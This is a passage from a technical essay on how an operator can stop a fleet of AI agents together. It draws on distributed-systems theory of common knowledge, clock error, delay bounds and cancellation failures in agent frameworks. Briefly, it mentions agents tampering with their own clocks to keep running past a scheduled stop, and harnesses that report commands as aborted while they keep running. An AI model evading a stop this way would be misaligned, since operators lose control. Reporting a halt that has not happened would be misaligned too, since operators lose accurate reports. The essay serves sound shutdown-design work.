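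Current data centres do far better than that. AWS's *Amazon Time Sync Service expands microsecond-accurate time to 27 EC2 instance types* (2024) announced that more of the machines Amazon rents out could use local reference clocks that GPS keeps on time. *Democratizing and Scaling Accurate Time for Distributed Applications* (Levinson and Ridoux, 2025) gives error bounds for clocks inside those machines of about 80 microseconds with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), the usual way of setting clocks over a network, and about 20 microseconds with a hardware clock that uses the Precision Time Protocol (PTP). The documentation of *ClockBound*, a program that calculates such bounds, defines the error bound as the maximum difference between a machine's local time and UTC, the international time standard. Two clocks can be off in opposite directions, so the gap between them can be twice the error bound.

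| Time source | Error of one clock | Largest gap between two clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Messages on the fleet's own network, 1,000 machines | No fixed reference | 479.5 milliseconds at best |
| The example fleet's time source | 10 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds |
| Amazon, NTP | About 80 microseconds | About 160 microseconds |
| Amazon, PTP hardware clock | About 20 microseconds | About 40 microseconds |

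According to AWS's *Set the time reference on your EC2 instance*, any of its rented machines can use NTP, but the more accurate time sources are available only on supported machines that the customer launches in a special group. If a fleet also runs on office computers or with other providers, its least accurate clock limits how close together its agents can be guaranteed to stop.

AWS's *Amazon Time Sync Service now supports Nanosecond Hardware Packet Timestamps* (2025) also announced a feature with nanosecond timestamps. It marks each incoming network packet with the time before any software handles it, which keeps software delays out of the timestamp. The timestamps are recorded in nanoseconds, but they come from the PTP hardware clock, as AWS's *Precision clock and time synchronization on your EC2 instance* explains, and that clock can be wrong by much more than a nanosecond.

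Even in a gap of 40 microseconds, a processor running at 3 gigahertz goes through 120,000 cycles. The agent's software also needs some time to detect that it should halt and then to halt, and that time varies from machine to machine.

### Why coordination works anyway

Even the muddy children never attain common knowledge by the standard of Theorem 8, since they do not all take in their father's words at exactly the same instant. Yet they seem to solve the puzzle, and people and computers make agreements all the time. Halpern and Moses ask whether this is a paradox. They answer in part that most tasks don't need exact simultaneity, and that acting within a short window of each other is often enough. There are also two explanations of why it can be reasonable to act as if one had common knowledge.

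Fagin and colleagues explain that temporal imprecision depends on how finely we divide time. In a model that counts in minutes, a difference of a few milliseconds may not appear. They describe the muddy children puzzle in rounds. The father speaks in one round, the children all answer in the next, and everything in a round happens at once. The children attain common knowledge in this model, but not in a finer one where each child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to hear and process what someone says.

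Fagin and colleagues test whether the coarse model is good enough by specifying what the children should do and checking whether they also do it in the finer model. Each child should answer "Yes" if they know whether they are muddy, and "No" otherwise. A child who sees k muddy foreheads can do this by answering "No" to the first k questions and "Yes" after that. This works in both models, as long as no child hears another's answer before giving their own and the father waits for all the answers before he asks again. If the children also had to answer simultaneously, the coarse model would wrongly imply that they succeed.

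The same test works for a fleet. Suppose the agents process invoices in numbered batches, and the operator wants them all to stop after batch 7. It doesn't matter if one agent finishes the batch a little after another, so the operator can treat the end of the batch as a single moment. But if no agent may run while another has halted, the operator can't ignore the time between the first agent stopping and the last.

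Coarser clocks would not make the agents stop at the same instant. If two clocks are 20 milliseconds apart and show only the minute, they agree almost always. But when the minute changes, one shows 12:00 while the other still shows 11:59, so two agents ordered to halt at 12:00 would halt 20 milliseconds apart.

### Acting as if

In their other explanation, Halpern and Moses keep the fine model and consider what the agents could ever find out. Suppose a rule determines what each agent believes from its local history, and some of these beliefs may be false. The rule is internally knowledge consistent if there is a set of possible runs in which all the beliefs are true, and every local history that an agent can ever have also occurs in one of those runs. So whatever happens, an agent's history fits a run in which its beliefs are true.

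For example, suppose R2 believes that sent(m) is common knowledge as soon as it sends m, and D2 believes this as soon as m arrives. If m is slow, R2 is wrong for ε seconds. But if nothing else happens, neither can discover the mistake, because everything each sees would also fit m arriving immediately.

A reply can show R2 that it was wrong. If D2 answers at once and the answer arrives 2ε after R2 sent its message, both messages must have been slow.

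A controller that treats its agents as stopped as soon as it sends the order may be wrong for up to 500 milliseconds. If it gives their work to replacements during that time, an old agent and a new one might pay the same invoice before anyone discovers the mistake.

Moses's thesis applies the idea to clocks. It shows that agents can safely act as if their clocks were perfectly synchronised, provided the clocks differ by no more than the smallest time difference the agents can measure between machines. He compares this to the bits in a computer. Physically, a bit is sometimes between 0 and 1, but hardware designers handle this so that programmers can ignore it.

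The example fleet does not quite meet this condition. Suppose a message takes 25 milliseconds, the sender's clock is 10 milliseconds fast and the receiver's is 10 milliseconds slow. The receiver subtracts the sending time in the message from the arrival time on its own clock and gets only 5 milliseconds. No message on this network can take less than 20, so the receiver can tell that the clocks disagree. If its software assumes perfect clocks and discards messages with impossible travel times, it could discard a genuine stop order. If messages always took between 40 and 480 milliseconds, the clock errors could never produce an impossible travel time, and the agents could not tell from travel times that their clocks disagree.

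However, even if agents can tell that their clocks disagree, they may be unable to exploit the gap between their halts. Suppose an operator wants a simultaneous stop so that no running agent can start replacements for halted ones, and all the agents already have an order to halt at a stated clock time. If halting itself takes no time, the first and last agents halt at most 20 milliseconds apart. News of the first halt takes at least 20 milliseconds to reach another agent, so no agent can react to it before it halts too. The stop therefore prevents replacements as well as a simultaneous one would, but with no margin. If the clocks agreed to within 40 microseconds, the margin would be almost the full 20 milliseconds. The argument fails if two agents can notice each other faster, for example because they share a machine.

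Someone outside the fleet may still see the gap, because internal knowledge consistency concerns only the information that reaches the agents. If two agents halt 15 milliseconds apart and their machines' logs are accurate to 20 microseconds, an auditor comparing the logs can measure the gap to within 40 microseconds.

The gap between stopping times can also affect outsiders. Halpern and Moses mention that the sites of a distributed database usually record a transaction at slightly different times, leaving a "window of vulnerability" when their histories are inconsistent. A customer who asks two sites during this window can get two different answers. Similarly, if one trading agent has halted and withdrawn its offers while another's offers still stand, a trader with a faster connection could take advantage by accepting the remaining offers. That trade would have happened even if the agents'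 own records were consistent with a simultaneous halt.

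## Stopping within a fixed window

A fleet can guarantee that all its agents stop within a short window, though not at exactly one instant, if every message arrives within a known time. The agents then have ε-common knowledge, a weaker form of common knowledge in which all agents come to know a fact within ε time units of one another.

Halpern and Moses define it much as they define common knowledge. E^ε φ holds at time t if some interval of length ε contains t and each agent knows φ at some moment in that interval. The moment can differ from agent to agent. ε-common knowledge, written C^ε φ, is then the greatest solution X of

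X ≡ E^ε(φ ∧ X)

Let φ be the fact that the controller has ordered a stop, and suppose each agent halts as soon as it knows C^ε φ, meaning that φ is ε-common knowledge. When the first agent halts, C^ε φ is true, because agents know only truths. By the equation, every agent then knows C^ε φ at some moment in an interval of length ε that contains the first halt. No agent knew it before the first one did, so all the others halt within ε of the first. Fagin and colleagues state this result and its converse: if a protocol guarantees that agents halt no more than ε apart, then whenever one of them halts, it is ε-common knowledge that at least one is halting.

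The equation implies an endless list of levels, E^ε φ, E^ε E^ε φ and so on, but the list alone may leave an agent with no moment at which to halt. Each level requires only that the agent know something at some point in a window, and that point can differ from level to level. For example, consider the statements that it is between 1/2 and 1 second past noon, between 3/4 and 1 second past, between 7/8 and 1 second past, and so on. Each is true at some moment during that second, but they are never all true at once. An agent could likewise know each level at some moment without ever knowing all of them at once.

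This difficulty depends on time being continuous. Fagin and colleagues model time in whole steps and say that C^ε can be written as an infinite list. Halpern and Moses add that the list and the equation also agree for any fact that stays true once it becomes true, provided the agents remember their full histories. "The controller has ordered a stop" is such a fact. For facts that can later become false, only the equation guarantees that the agents act together.

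Facts that can change are a poor basis for a stop, because C^ε φ guarantees only that φ is true at some moment within ε of the present. If agents halt because a payment queue is empty, new payments may arrive before the last agent halts.

### A broadcast to the whole fleet

If a broadcast order reaches every agent between L and L + ε time units after the controller sends it, the agents gain ε-common knowledge that at least one of them has received it. Halpern and Moses call ε the broadcast spread.

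1. Once one agent has the order, all the others receive it within ε of that first receipt, and each knows ψ when it does. So ψ → E^ε ψ holds throughout the system.
2. C^ε obeys the same kind of induction rule as common knowledge, which turns this into ψ → C^ε ψ.
3. An agent can receive the order only if the controller sent it, so it is also ε-common knowledge that the controller sent it.

In the example fleet, L is 20 milliseconds and ε is 480 milliseconds, as long as every order arrives. If the controller sends all 1,000 orders at once and each agent halts on receipt, all the agents halt within 480 milliseconds of one another. The agents don't have to exchange messages or work out what the others know.

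The window depends on the spread of the delays, not on their length. If every message took between 10.02 and 10.5 seconds, the agents would stop much later but still within 480 milliseconds of one another. The window also depends on how the controller sends the orders. If it sends them one at a time, a millisecond apart, the last order leaves 999 milliseconds after the first, and the window grows to 1,479 milliseconds.

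A controller that also has to stop something of its own can act closer in time to the agents by waiting after it sends the order. Halpern and Moses remark that R2 and D2, whose messages take either no time or ε, can achieve ε/2-common knowledge. If R2 acts ε/2 after sending and D2 acts on receipt, they never act more than ε/2 apart. In the example fleet, the controller should act 260 milliseconds after sending the order, so that it acts within 240 milliseconds of every agent. The agents may still act 480 milliseconds apart.

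Some fleets need different windows for different agents. For each ordered pair of agents, *Timely Common Knowledge* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2013) limits how long after the first agent acts the second may act. Its example is a car wash, where a drying robot must start after two washing robots have finished but before water stains form. The paper replaces the single fact X with one fact for each agent, defined by what that agent knows about when the other agents' facts hold. If the limits can be met, the agents meet them as early as possible when each acts as soon as its own fact holds.

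For example, agent W, which monitors the dangerous agent X, should halt after X but no more than a second later. If the controller sends both agents the order at the same time, W can wait 480 milliseconds after its own order arrives. By then X must have its order too, and if X halts on receipt, W halts between 0 and 960 milliseconds after it. On a network that can lose messages, W had to wait for a report from X, but here the delay bound makes that report unnecessary.

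### When delays have no bound

Halpern and Moses's Theorem 11 shows that if message delays have no upper bound, messages cannot produce ε-common knowledge for any ε. If ψ is not ε-common knowledge at time t in a run where no message arrives before time t + ε, then it is not ε-common knowledge at time t in any run with the same start and clock readings. The proof is again by induction on the number of messages received.

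Suppose an operator promises that all its agents will halt within an hour of each other. Agent A receives the order, but agent B's copy might take two hours, so A cannot safely halt yet. Acknowledgements don't solve this, just as they didn't on a network that loses messages, because the last one might also take two hours. A window of a year would fail too, because a message might take longer than a year.

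If every message eventually arrives, the operator loses only the guarantee about how far apart the halts will be.

Delays may have no usable bound in several common situations:

- **The public internet.** Its basic protocols set no maximum delivery time. An operator may find that 99.9% of orders arrive within a second, but that supports a claim about probability, not a guaranteed window.
- **Queues.** If a stop order waits in the same queue as ordinary work, its delay depends on everything ahead of it. A queue with no limit on its length or on the duration of each job gives no bound.
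- **Sleeping devices.** If someone closes a laptop at 6 p.m. on Friday and opens it at 9 a.m. on Monday, an order can wait for 63 hours.

A sleeping agent does no harm, so an operator could reasonably count it as stopped if its software always checks for orders before doing anything else on waking. Otherwise it might resume a payment before reading the order to stop. The agent must also stay halted if it cannot reach the controller.

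Agents in data centres can be dormant too. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* that sessions in real use often wait minutes to hours between steps while keeping their state. A count of busy processes would miss these agents, although any of them could resume.

An operator can restore a bound on stopping time by leaving out agents it cannot reach within, say, 500 milliseconds, but those agents may still be running. One way to cut them off is to use permissions that expire unless renewed.

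### When an agent halts and when its effects end

Agents stop starting new actions within the 480-millisecond window, but actions already under way can continue after it. In the example fleet, actions last up to 60 seconds, so the last effect can come 60.5 seconds after the controller sends the order, while an idle agent can be finished after 20 milliseconds. The window for effects is therefore 60.48 seconds, 126 times as long as the window for halts.

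Faster messages barely help:

| Fleet | Last agent halts | Last effect ends |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.5 seconds | 60.5 seconds |
| Longest message delay cut to 50 milliseconds | 0.05 seconds | 60.05 seconds |
| Longest action cut to 10 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 10.5 seconds |
| Longest action cut to 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

An operator can shorten actions by splitting a long job into pieces and checking for a stop order before each one. This works for a job that processes 10,000 files but is less suitable for a payment, where a stop between two pieces could leave the money in neither account.

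The other approach is to interrupt the action, but current agent software often fails to do that. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. One test started a tool on a separate worker thread and then cancelled the run. In all five Python frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, the tool's effect still happened after the calling program had been told of the cancellation. Cancellation worked in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested a tool written as asynchronous code, which Python can interrupt while it waits. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, the effect happened even when the tool was asynchronous.

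These tests used small programs built to expose the fault, so they show that it exists but not how often it occurs in practice. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) found the same problem in a different kind of software, a harness, which runs a model's tools and passes it the results. In all three trials of Joshi's own harness, when the user interrupted a 30-second command, the harness immediately reported it as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work.

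An interruption can also arrive late. Khan tested Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably, which delivers cancellations to a running task only when the task sends a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still working. A task that sent heartbeats stopped without causing its effect, while an otherwise identical task without them carried on. If a task sends a heartbeat every ten seconds, a cancellation may take ten seconds to reach it, in addition to the message delay.

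Khan proposes a separate gate that every action must pass before it can affect the outside world. After a stop, the gate blocks all new actions. If an agent spends 59 seconds preparing a payment and submits it in the last second, the gate can block the payment even though nobody interrupted the preparation. The gate added about a millisecond to each write. While keeping a durable record, it could handle about 12,000 requests per second, or 12 for each agent in the example fleet.

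A single gate also avoids much of the coordination problem. Closing it is one event on one machine, so there is one moment after which no agent can get a new effect approved, even though the agents halt at different times. This works only if every effect goes through the gate, and closing the gate does not stop effects it has already approved.

### Where the delay comes from

Network delay is often the smallest part of the time it takes to stop an agent. Much larger delays can come from the model, the tools, the job queue and outside services.

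In *Held While Waiting*, Sreenivasa (2026) measured how long customer-service agents waited for each model reply. The median wait was about 2.7 seconds, and in 90% of steps it was between 1.7 and 6.5 seconds. Each extra token (a word or part of a word) in the reply added about 19 milliseconds, so 1,000 more tokens would add about 19 seconds. Longer conversations did not increase the wait over the range tested.

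Coding agents take longer. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work:

| | Median | 90% are shorter than | 99% are shorter than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model generation | 5.7 seconds | 22.2 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Tool call | 0.3 seconds | 13.6 seconds | 3.6 minutes |

A model call need not delay a stop, because the model's reply has no outside effect until other software acts on it. The harness can halt the agent at once and discard the reply. But if the harness checks for orders only between steps, the agent finishes its current step before it stops. Suppose the example fleet's model calls take up to 90 seconds. An order that arrives just after a check could then wait for a 90-second model call and a 60-second action, so the last agent would halt 150.5 seconds after the controller sent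 the order. Worse, the agent would start that action up to 90 seconds after the order arrived. Joshi recommends checking for orders before every tool call and every new model request.

Sending the stop order as a chat message is also unreliable. Zhu and colleagues note that when a user sends a message while the agent is working, the model receives it with the next tool result. A tool that runs for an hour can therefore delay the stop order by up to an hour.

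In Zhu and colleagues' data, only 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but these made up 85% of all tool-call time. So if a stop order arrives at a random moment during a tool call, there is an 85% chance that the call is one of these long ones. Some of them are waiting for a person to answer a question, so the chance that the call still has effects to come is probably lower.

These figures suggest that a 60-second limit on actions would not hold for coding agents unless the operator enforced it. A timeout would enforce the limit only if it ended the action. In Joshi's harness, a command with a three-second limit kept running after the harness reported a timeout, and held up the agent for 45 seconds. Khan found three frameworks in which actions took effect after a reported timeout. OpenAI's Agents SDK avoided the problem by not allowing timeouts on tools it could not interrupt.

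*Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports that tools take 13% to 48% of total running time, depending on the task and the harness, and that the harness's own processing takes up to 9%.

Chang and colleagues found that tasks using the same component could differ in duration by a factor of up to 32, so short tasks in a shared job queue got stuck behind long ones. A stop order in that queue would get stuck too, which is a good reason to give stop orders a separate channel. The queue can also hold jobs that an agent submitted before it halted. If a separate program runs those jobs, it may start one long after the agent has stopped, so the operator has to stop the queue as well.

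Once a bank has accepted a payment or a cloud provider has accepted a job from an agent, that service's own procedures determine when the effect ends. The agent's operator can promise a time limit only if the service guarantees one or offers a cancellation that works within a known time. Past measurements are a weak substitute for such a guarantee. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) describes hourly tests of commercial model services over five days, in which the pattern of fluctuation in response times changed from day to day, perhaps because requests were queueing for the providers' processors. Paying for priority processing reduced both the delay and its variation, but lower variation does not guarantee a maximum delay.

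### What a promised window must include

"We can stop all our agents within half a second" could be true of the example fleet's halts and false of its payments. A promised window should name its delay bound, the agents it covers and what happens to actions in flight. For the example fleet, the operator could say:

> If the network delivers every order within 500 milliseconds of the controller sending it, every agent on the fleet's register will stop starting new actions within that time. Actions already begun will end within another 60 seconds.

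The delay bound has to cover the whole path from the controller to the software that halts the agent, including queues and the time between checks. The operator should also state when the window starts. If a person takes ten minutes to approve the stop, a half-second window that starts when the controller sends the order leaves out almost all of the delay.

The register needs to include agents that other agents have started. Suppose the controller can reach only the first generation, and before halting, each agent forwards the order to any agents it has started. Each generation adds a delay of 20 to 500 milliseconds, so the third receives the order 60 to 1,500 milliseconds after the controller sends it. With three generations, the window for the fleet is 1,480 milliseconds instead of 480. If the number of generations has no limit, there is no fixed window.

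The 60-second limit holds only if the operator can enforce it and no action leaves work running at an outside service. If agents can start cloud jobs that last six hours, the operator must either cancel those jobs as part of the stop or state the limit as six hours.

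## Stopping at a stated clock time

If agents halt as soon as they receive an order, the controller can't guarantee that they all stop within a window narrower than the spread of message delays, which is 480 milliseconds in the example fleet. The controller can narrow the window by putting a future time T in the order. If the order reaches every agent before T, each halts when its own clock reads T. The fleet's clocks agree to within 20 milliseconds, so the agents all stop within 20 milliseconds of each other. They then have timestamped common knowledge of the order, which means that each agent knows of it when its own clock reads T, knows that the others know of it when theirs read T, and so on.

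### Knowledge at a clock reading

Halpern and Moses write K_i^T φ for "when agent i's clock reads T, agent i knows φ". E^T φ means that K_i^T φ holds for every agent in the group. Timestamped common knowledge, C^T φ, is then the greatest solution X of

X ≡ E^T(φ ∧ X)

In this version of the R2 and D2 example, the two clocks differ by at most δ and messages arrive within ε. When R2's clock reads t_S, R2 sends a message m that includes the sending time and states that m will arrive by T_0 = t_S + ε + δ on both clocks.

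1. R2's clock reads at most t_S + ε when m arrives. D2's clock may be δ ahead, so it reads at most T_0.
2. When D2's clock reads T_0, D2 therefore knows sent(m). R2 has known it all along. So sent(m) → E^(T_0) sent(m).
3. C^T obeys the same kind of induction rule as common knowledge, which gives sent(m) → C^(T_0) sent(m).

Without a sending time in the message, each level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" took another ε to reach. Here every level holds at T_0, because each processor knows what the other will know when the other's clock reads T_0, even if it doesn't know exactly when that will happen.

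C^T also behaves more like common knowledge than ε-common knowledge does. If φ changes within a window of length ε, everyone may know φ at one moment in the window and know that φ is false at another. C^T concerns only what each agent knows at T. An agent that knows at T that the controller has ordered a stop and that the order covers payment agents can conclude that payment agents have been ordered to stop.

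### What the clocks have to guarantee

The definition does not specify how far apart the agents' clocks reach T. Halpern and Moses's Theorem 12 gives three cases:

| Guarantee about the clocks | What holds when any agent's clock reads T | Resulting stop |
|---|---|---|
| All show identical times | C^T φ ≡ C φ | Simultaneous |
| All are within ε of each other | C^T φ → C^ε φ | All agents halt within ε |
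| Each reads T at some time | C^T φ → C^◇ φ | All-or-none, with no deadline |

No real fleet has identical clocks, so the example fleet falls under the second case. The third case covers a laptop whose clock is three hours slow. Its agent halts three hours late, but it does halt. Even this weak guarantee can fail if a correction makes a clock jump from 2:59:59 to 3:00:01, because the clock then never reads 3:00:00. An agent should therefore halt at the first reading at or after T.

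Theorem 12 also extends the earlier impossibility results to scheduled stops. If messages can take arbitrarily long, they cannot produce ε-common knowledge of an order, and so cannot produce timestamped common knowledge of it on clocks that stay within ε of each other. The order might arrive after T, however late the controller sets T. If the network can lose messages permanently, even the all-or-none stop in the third case remains impossible.

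### Twenty milliseconds instead of 480

Suppose the controller's clock reads t when it sends the order to the example fleet. The order takes at most 500 milliseconds, and an agent's clock may be 20 milliseconds ahead of the controller's. The earliest safe choice of T is therefore t + 520 milliseconds.

| | Stop on receipt | Stop at t + 520 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Agents halt, counted from sending | After 20 to 500 milliseconds | After 500 to 540 milliseconds |
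| Largest gap between two halts | 480 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds |
| Last action in flight ends | After 60.5 seconds | After 60.54 seconds |

The two rightmost entries in the first row show that a scheduled stop keeps agents running longer. The first agent to halt on schedule halts no earlier than the last agent would have if each had halted on receipt. An agent that got the order after 20 milliseconds runs for another 480 to 520 milliseconds. If delays average 260 milliseconds, the schedule adds an average of 260 milliseconds of running time per agent, or 260 agent-seconds across the fleet. If each agent sends ten attack requests a second, the fleet would send 2,600 more.

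More accurate clocks narrow the window within which the agents halt, but hardly let them halt sooner. With clocks accurate to 20 microseconds, like those that Levinson and Ridoux describe, the window would shrink to 40 microseconds, but T could be no earlier than t + 500.04 milliseconds. If messages could take up to ten seconds, with the original clocks, the controller would have to set T 10.02 seconds ahead, but the agents would still halt within 20 milliseconds of each other.

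### When the wait is worth it

Scheduling a stop makes sense when harm comes from some agents running while others have halted, and stopping on receipt makes sense when harm comes from each extra moment of running. For the example fleet, a schedule shortens the mixed period by up to 460 milliseconds but adds 260 agent-seconds of running. It reduces total harm only if the mixture itself does more harm per second than about 565 running agents.

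Agents attacking outside computers clearly fail this test. Trading agents might pass it, since a faster trader can exploit a group in which only some agents have stopped, and half a second of ordinary trading may cost little by comparison.

An operator can also split the order to stop into two steps. Each trading agent stops making new offers when it receives the order, then withdraws its existing offers at T. Only the part of the work that would do harm if some agents stopped before others has to continue until T.

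A schedule can also let agents finish their work. Suppose the controller sets T to t + 60.52 seconds. Once an agent has the order, it starts only actions it can finish before its clock reads T. An action begun just before the order arrived also ends in time, because actions last at most 60 seconds. At T, no agent has an action in progress. This suits planned maintenance better than an emergency, and it depends on the agents knowing how long their actions will take.

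### What breaks the window

If an order takes 700 milliseconds to arrive, the stop time T has already passed. The agent should then halt at once, 160 to 200 milliseconds after the others. If its software discarded expired messages, the agent would throw away the order and keep running. Setting T a few seconds later leaves time to resend lost orders, but the agents run longer.

An agent with a fast clock halts early, but never before the order arrives. A slow clock is more dangerous, since an agent whose clock is three hours slow runs three hours too long. To limit this, each agent could start a 520-millisecond timer when it receives the order, and halt when the timer runs out or its clock reads T, whichever comes first. If the clocks are as accurate as they should be, the timer never runs out before the agent's clock reads T, because the order takes at least 20 milliseconds to arrive and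 the last agent halts 540 milliseconds after the controller sends it. If an agent's clock is badly slow, the timer halts the agent within 1.02 seconds of the controller sending the order.

Clocks also drift if nothing corrects them. The processor counters that computers use to keep time can run fast or slow by around 50 parts per million, according to the UAPI Group's *UAPI.13 VMClock*, a specification for clocks in virtual machines. At that rate, a clock that starts out exact is off by 10 milliseconds after 200 seconds.

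Many agents run in virtual machines, which a cloud provider can pause or move to other hardware while they run. The UAPI Group warns that after such a move, software should treat the clock as inaccurate until it has synchronised again from scratch. VMClock includes a marker that changes when a move may have disrupted the clock. An agent with a pending stop could check this marker and halt immediately if it has changed.

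Restoring a machine from a snapshot taken before the stop order causes a different problem, because the restored agent's local history does not contain the order. VMClock has a separate counter that changes after a restoration. Software could use this counter to make the agent contact the controller before doing anything else.

An agent with an accurate clock can still act after T if it is paused at the wrong moment. It might check its clock, find that T has not come, and lose its processor before it sends a payment. When it resumes an hour later, after T, it sends the payment without checking the clock again. The recipient has to catch this, for example with a gate like Khan's, which has its own clock and refuses actions after T.

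An agent with administrator rights could set its clock back, or disconnect the clock from its time source and let it drift. The operator can put the clock and the halting software where the agent cannot change them, such as on the host that runs the agent's virtual machine.

An error that all the clocks share does less damage. If the time source is an hour slow and the controller uses it too, the agents still halt within 20 milliseconds of each other and about half a second after the order. But if a person sets T from a correct wristwatch, all the agents halt an hour late.

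### Waiting out clock error in Spanner

Google's database Spanner, which spreads data over many data centres, uses a clock service called TrueTime (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, 2013, *Spanner*). TrueTime makes clock error explicit by giving the time as an interval, from "earliest" to "latest", that is guaranteed to contain the true time.

The error bound is half the width of this interval. In Google's data centres, it rose from about 1 to 7 milliseconds and fell back each time a machine checked its time servers, which happened every 30 seconds. TrueTime assumed that a clock could drift by 200 microseconds per second between checks, which adds up to 6 milliseconds over 30 seconds. The remaining millisecond came from communication with the time servers.

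Spanner needs the interval because it gives every transaction a timestamp, and a slow clock could put the timestamps in the wrong order. In an example from *Spanner under the hood* (Judd, 2023), one machine stamps a transaction 1,000, and a second machine with a slow clock stamps a later transaction 995. Someone who reads the database as it stood at 995 sees the later transaction without the earlier one.

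Spanner prevents this with a rule called commit wait:

1. The server in charge of a transaction chooses a timestamp s no earlier than the "latest" end of its current interval.
2. It waits until the "earliest" end of its interval is later than s, so that s has certainly passed.
3. Only then does it let anyone see the result.

Any transaction that starts after the first has committed therefore starts after s in true time. Its timestamp is at least the "latest" end of an interval that contains the true time, so it is later than s. With an error bound of 4 milliseconds, the wait is about 8 milliseconds. The same rule would require a 20-millisecond wait on the example fleet's clocks.

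When the bound on clock error grows, Spanner waits longer and stays correct. Corbett and colleagues report that the bound rose for about an hour after Google shut down two time servers for maintenance. Waiting longer would not help a fleet of agents stop together, because it can preserve the order of events but cannot bring two halts closer in time.

Interval clocks let a fleet choose whether to err by halting early or late, whichever is safer. If each agent halts when the "latest" end of its interval reaches T, every agent that has the order in time halts no later than T in true time. An agent that loses contact with its time source halts earlier, because its interval widens. The controller must therefore set T late enough for orders to arrive before the agents halt.

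Spanner's closest equivalent to a scheduled stop is a change to the database's schema, the definition of its tables. Spanner gives the change a timestamp in the future, because an ordinary transaction might have millions of participants and would be infeasible. Reads and writes with earlier timestamps can go ahead, while those with later ones wait for the change.

The same idea could keep a scheduled stop from splitting payments. Suppose each payment has one timestamp, which the debit agent and the credit agent both use. If the timestamp is before T, both agents finish their halves, even if their clocks have passed T. Otherwise, neither starts. A 20-millisecond difference between their clocks no longer matters, because both agents compare the same timestamp with T. Both must still receive the stop order before they handle any payment stamped T or later, and they must keep running after T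 until they have finished the earlier payments.

All of this depends on the error bounds being correct. Google used both GPS receivers and atomic clocks, because they fail in different ways, and removed machines whose clocks drifted faster than the assumed limit. In its records, bad processors were six times more likely than bad clocks, so Corbett and colleagues considered TrueTime as trustworthy as any other software Spanner relies on. An operator that promises a 20-millisecond window needs similar evidence about its own clocks.

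Spanner still takes its timestamps from TrueTime, according to Google Cloud's *TrueTime and external consistency*. Judd reports that by 2023 TrueTime's uncertainty was below 1 millisecond in 99% of cases. Commit wait usually added no time, because it ran while Spanner was copying the data to other machines.

Google also offers Spanner Omni, a version that customers run on their own machines, without GPS receivers or atomic clocks. According to its documentation, on a page also titled *TrueTime and external consistency*, one database server provides the time for the whole deployment. Each machine calculates its interval from the network's round-trip time and possible clock drift. This version of TrueTime does not support moving a running virtual machine, except on approved machine types.

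Software outside Google can get similar intervals from *ClockBound*, which also reports whether the clock is synchronised or running freely. An agent whose clock is not synchronised could then halt as soon as it receives the stop order, instead of waiting for T.

### Phase numbers as clocks

A clock in Theorem 12 can measure something other than seconds. Many distributed protocols work in numbered phases, and Halpern and Moses suggest treating the phase number as a clock reading. The machines may finish phase k at different moments and still have timestamped common knowledge, with "the end of phase k" as the timestamp.

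The invoice agents that stop after batch 7, for example, need no synchronised clocks, and when they have all halted, all have finished the same batches. But if one agent takes a minute over batch 7 and another takes an hour, they halt 59 minutes apart. If an agent gets stuck in batch 7, it never reaches T, and even the weakest case of Theorem 12 no longer applies.

The order must also arrive before any agent finishes batch 7. If the agents need the controller's permission to start each batch, the controller can include the order in its permission for batch 7. Any agent that starts that batch will then already know that it is the last.

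Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) points out that a system can meet a specification stated in physical time only if it contains real clocks. A phase number, such as a batch number, is therefore enough to guarantee that no agent starts batch 8, but guaranteeing that no agent runs after 3 p.m. requires real clocks.

In *Simulating synchronized clocks and common knowledge in distributed systems* (1993), Neiger and Toueg use a similar distinction to show when designers can ignore the difference between timestamped and true common knowledge. For a large class of problems, machines can use logical clocks as if they were perfectly synchronised. Logical clocks are counters that advance with events and messages instead of measuring seconds. Neiger and Toueg also give a method of broadcasting facts, which designers can treat as if it produced common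 knowledge for the same problems.

These are problems whose solutions depend only on what happens at each machine and in what order, not on when it happens in real time. The reason is that we can take any run and move each agent's events to the times its own clock showed. Every agent's local history stays the same, but all the clocks are now right. This works as long as no message then arrives before it was sent. The example fleet just meets that condition, because its messages take at least 20 milliseconds and its clocks differ by at most 20 milliseconds.

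If anyone can check a rule from the agents' records, a designer can work it out as if all the agents reached T together. An example is the rule that both halves of a payment go ahead only if the payment's timestamp is before T. The designer can't do this for a promise that no customer will ever find one agent halted and another still running, because whether that promise holds depends on the real time between the halts.

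## Stopping eventually, and confirming that every agent has stopped

If every message eventually arrives, a fleet can guarantee that either all of its agents eventually stop or none do, even when message delays have no bound. This requires the agents to have eventual common knowledge of the order to stop.

Halpern and Moses point out that a broadcast is enough to produce eventual common knowledge. Here m is the order, and E^◇ φ means that each agent knows φ at some time in the run.

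1. If the controller sends m, every agent receives it at some time and then knows sent(m). So sent(m) → E^◇ sent(m) holds throughout the system.
2. The induction rule for E^◇ turns this into sent(m) → C^◇ sent(m).
3. An agent that receives m knows sent(m), so it also knows C^◇ sent(m). It can halt at once, because every other agent has received the order or will receive it.

E^◇ covers the whole run, past and future, so the order is eventual common knowledge from the moment the controller sends it, before any agent has heard of it.

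A guarantee that every agent will eventually stop is the weakest of the guarantees about joint stopping. Suppose 999 agents halt within a second, but the order takes three weeks to reach the last one. If that agent sends ten attack requests a second, it sends about 18 million more before it halts, and the guarantee still holds. No log could ever prove that the guarantee was broken, because an agent still running after a year might receive its order the next day.

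Whatever the agents themselves know, the controller never knows that they have all halted unless it receives replies or delays are bounded.

### One reply from each agent

When the last agent halts, each agent knows that it has halted itself, but perhaps nobody knows that they all have. Halpern and Moses call this distributed knowledge: someone who knew everything that each agent knows would know that the whole fleet has stopped. Confirming the stop means gathering this knowledge at the controller. They call this kind of step fact discovery, and one of their examples is detecting deadlock. A confirmed stop does not require what they call fact publication, which is making a fact common knowledge.

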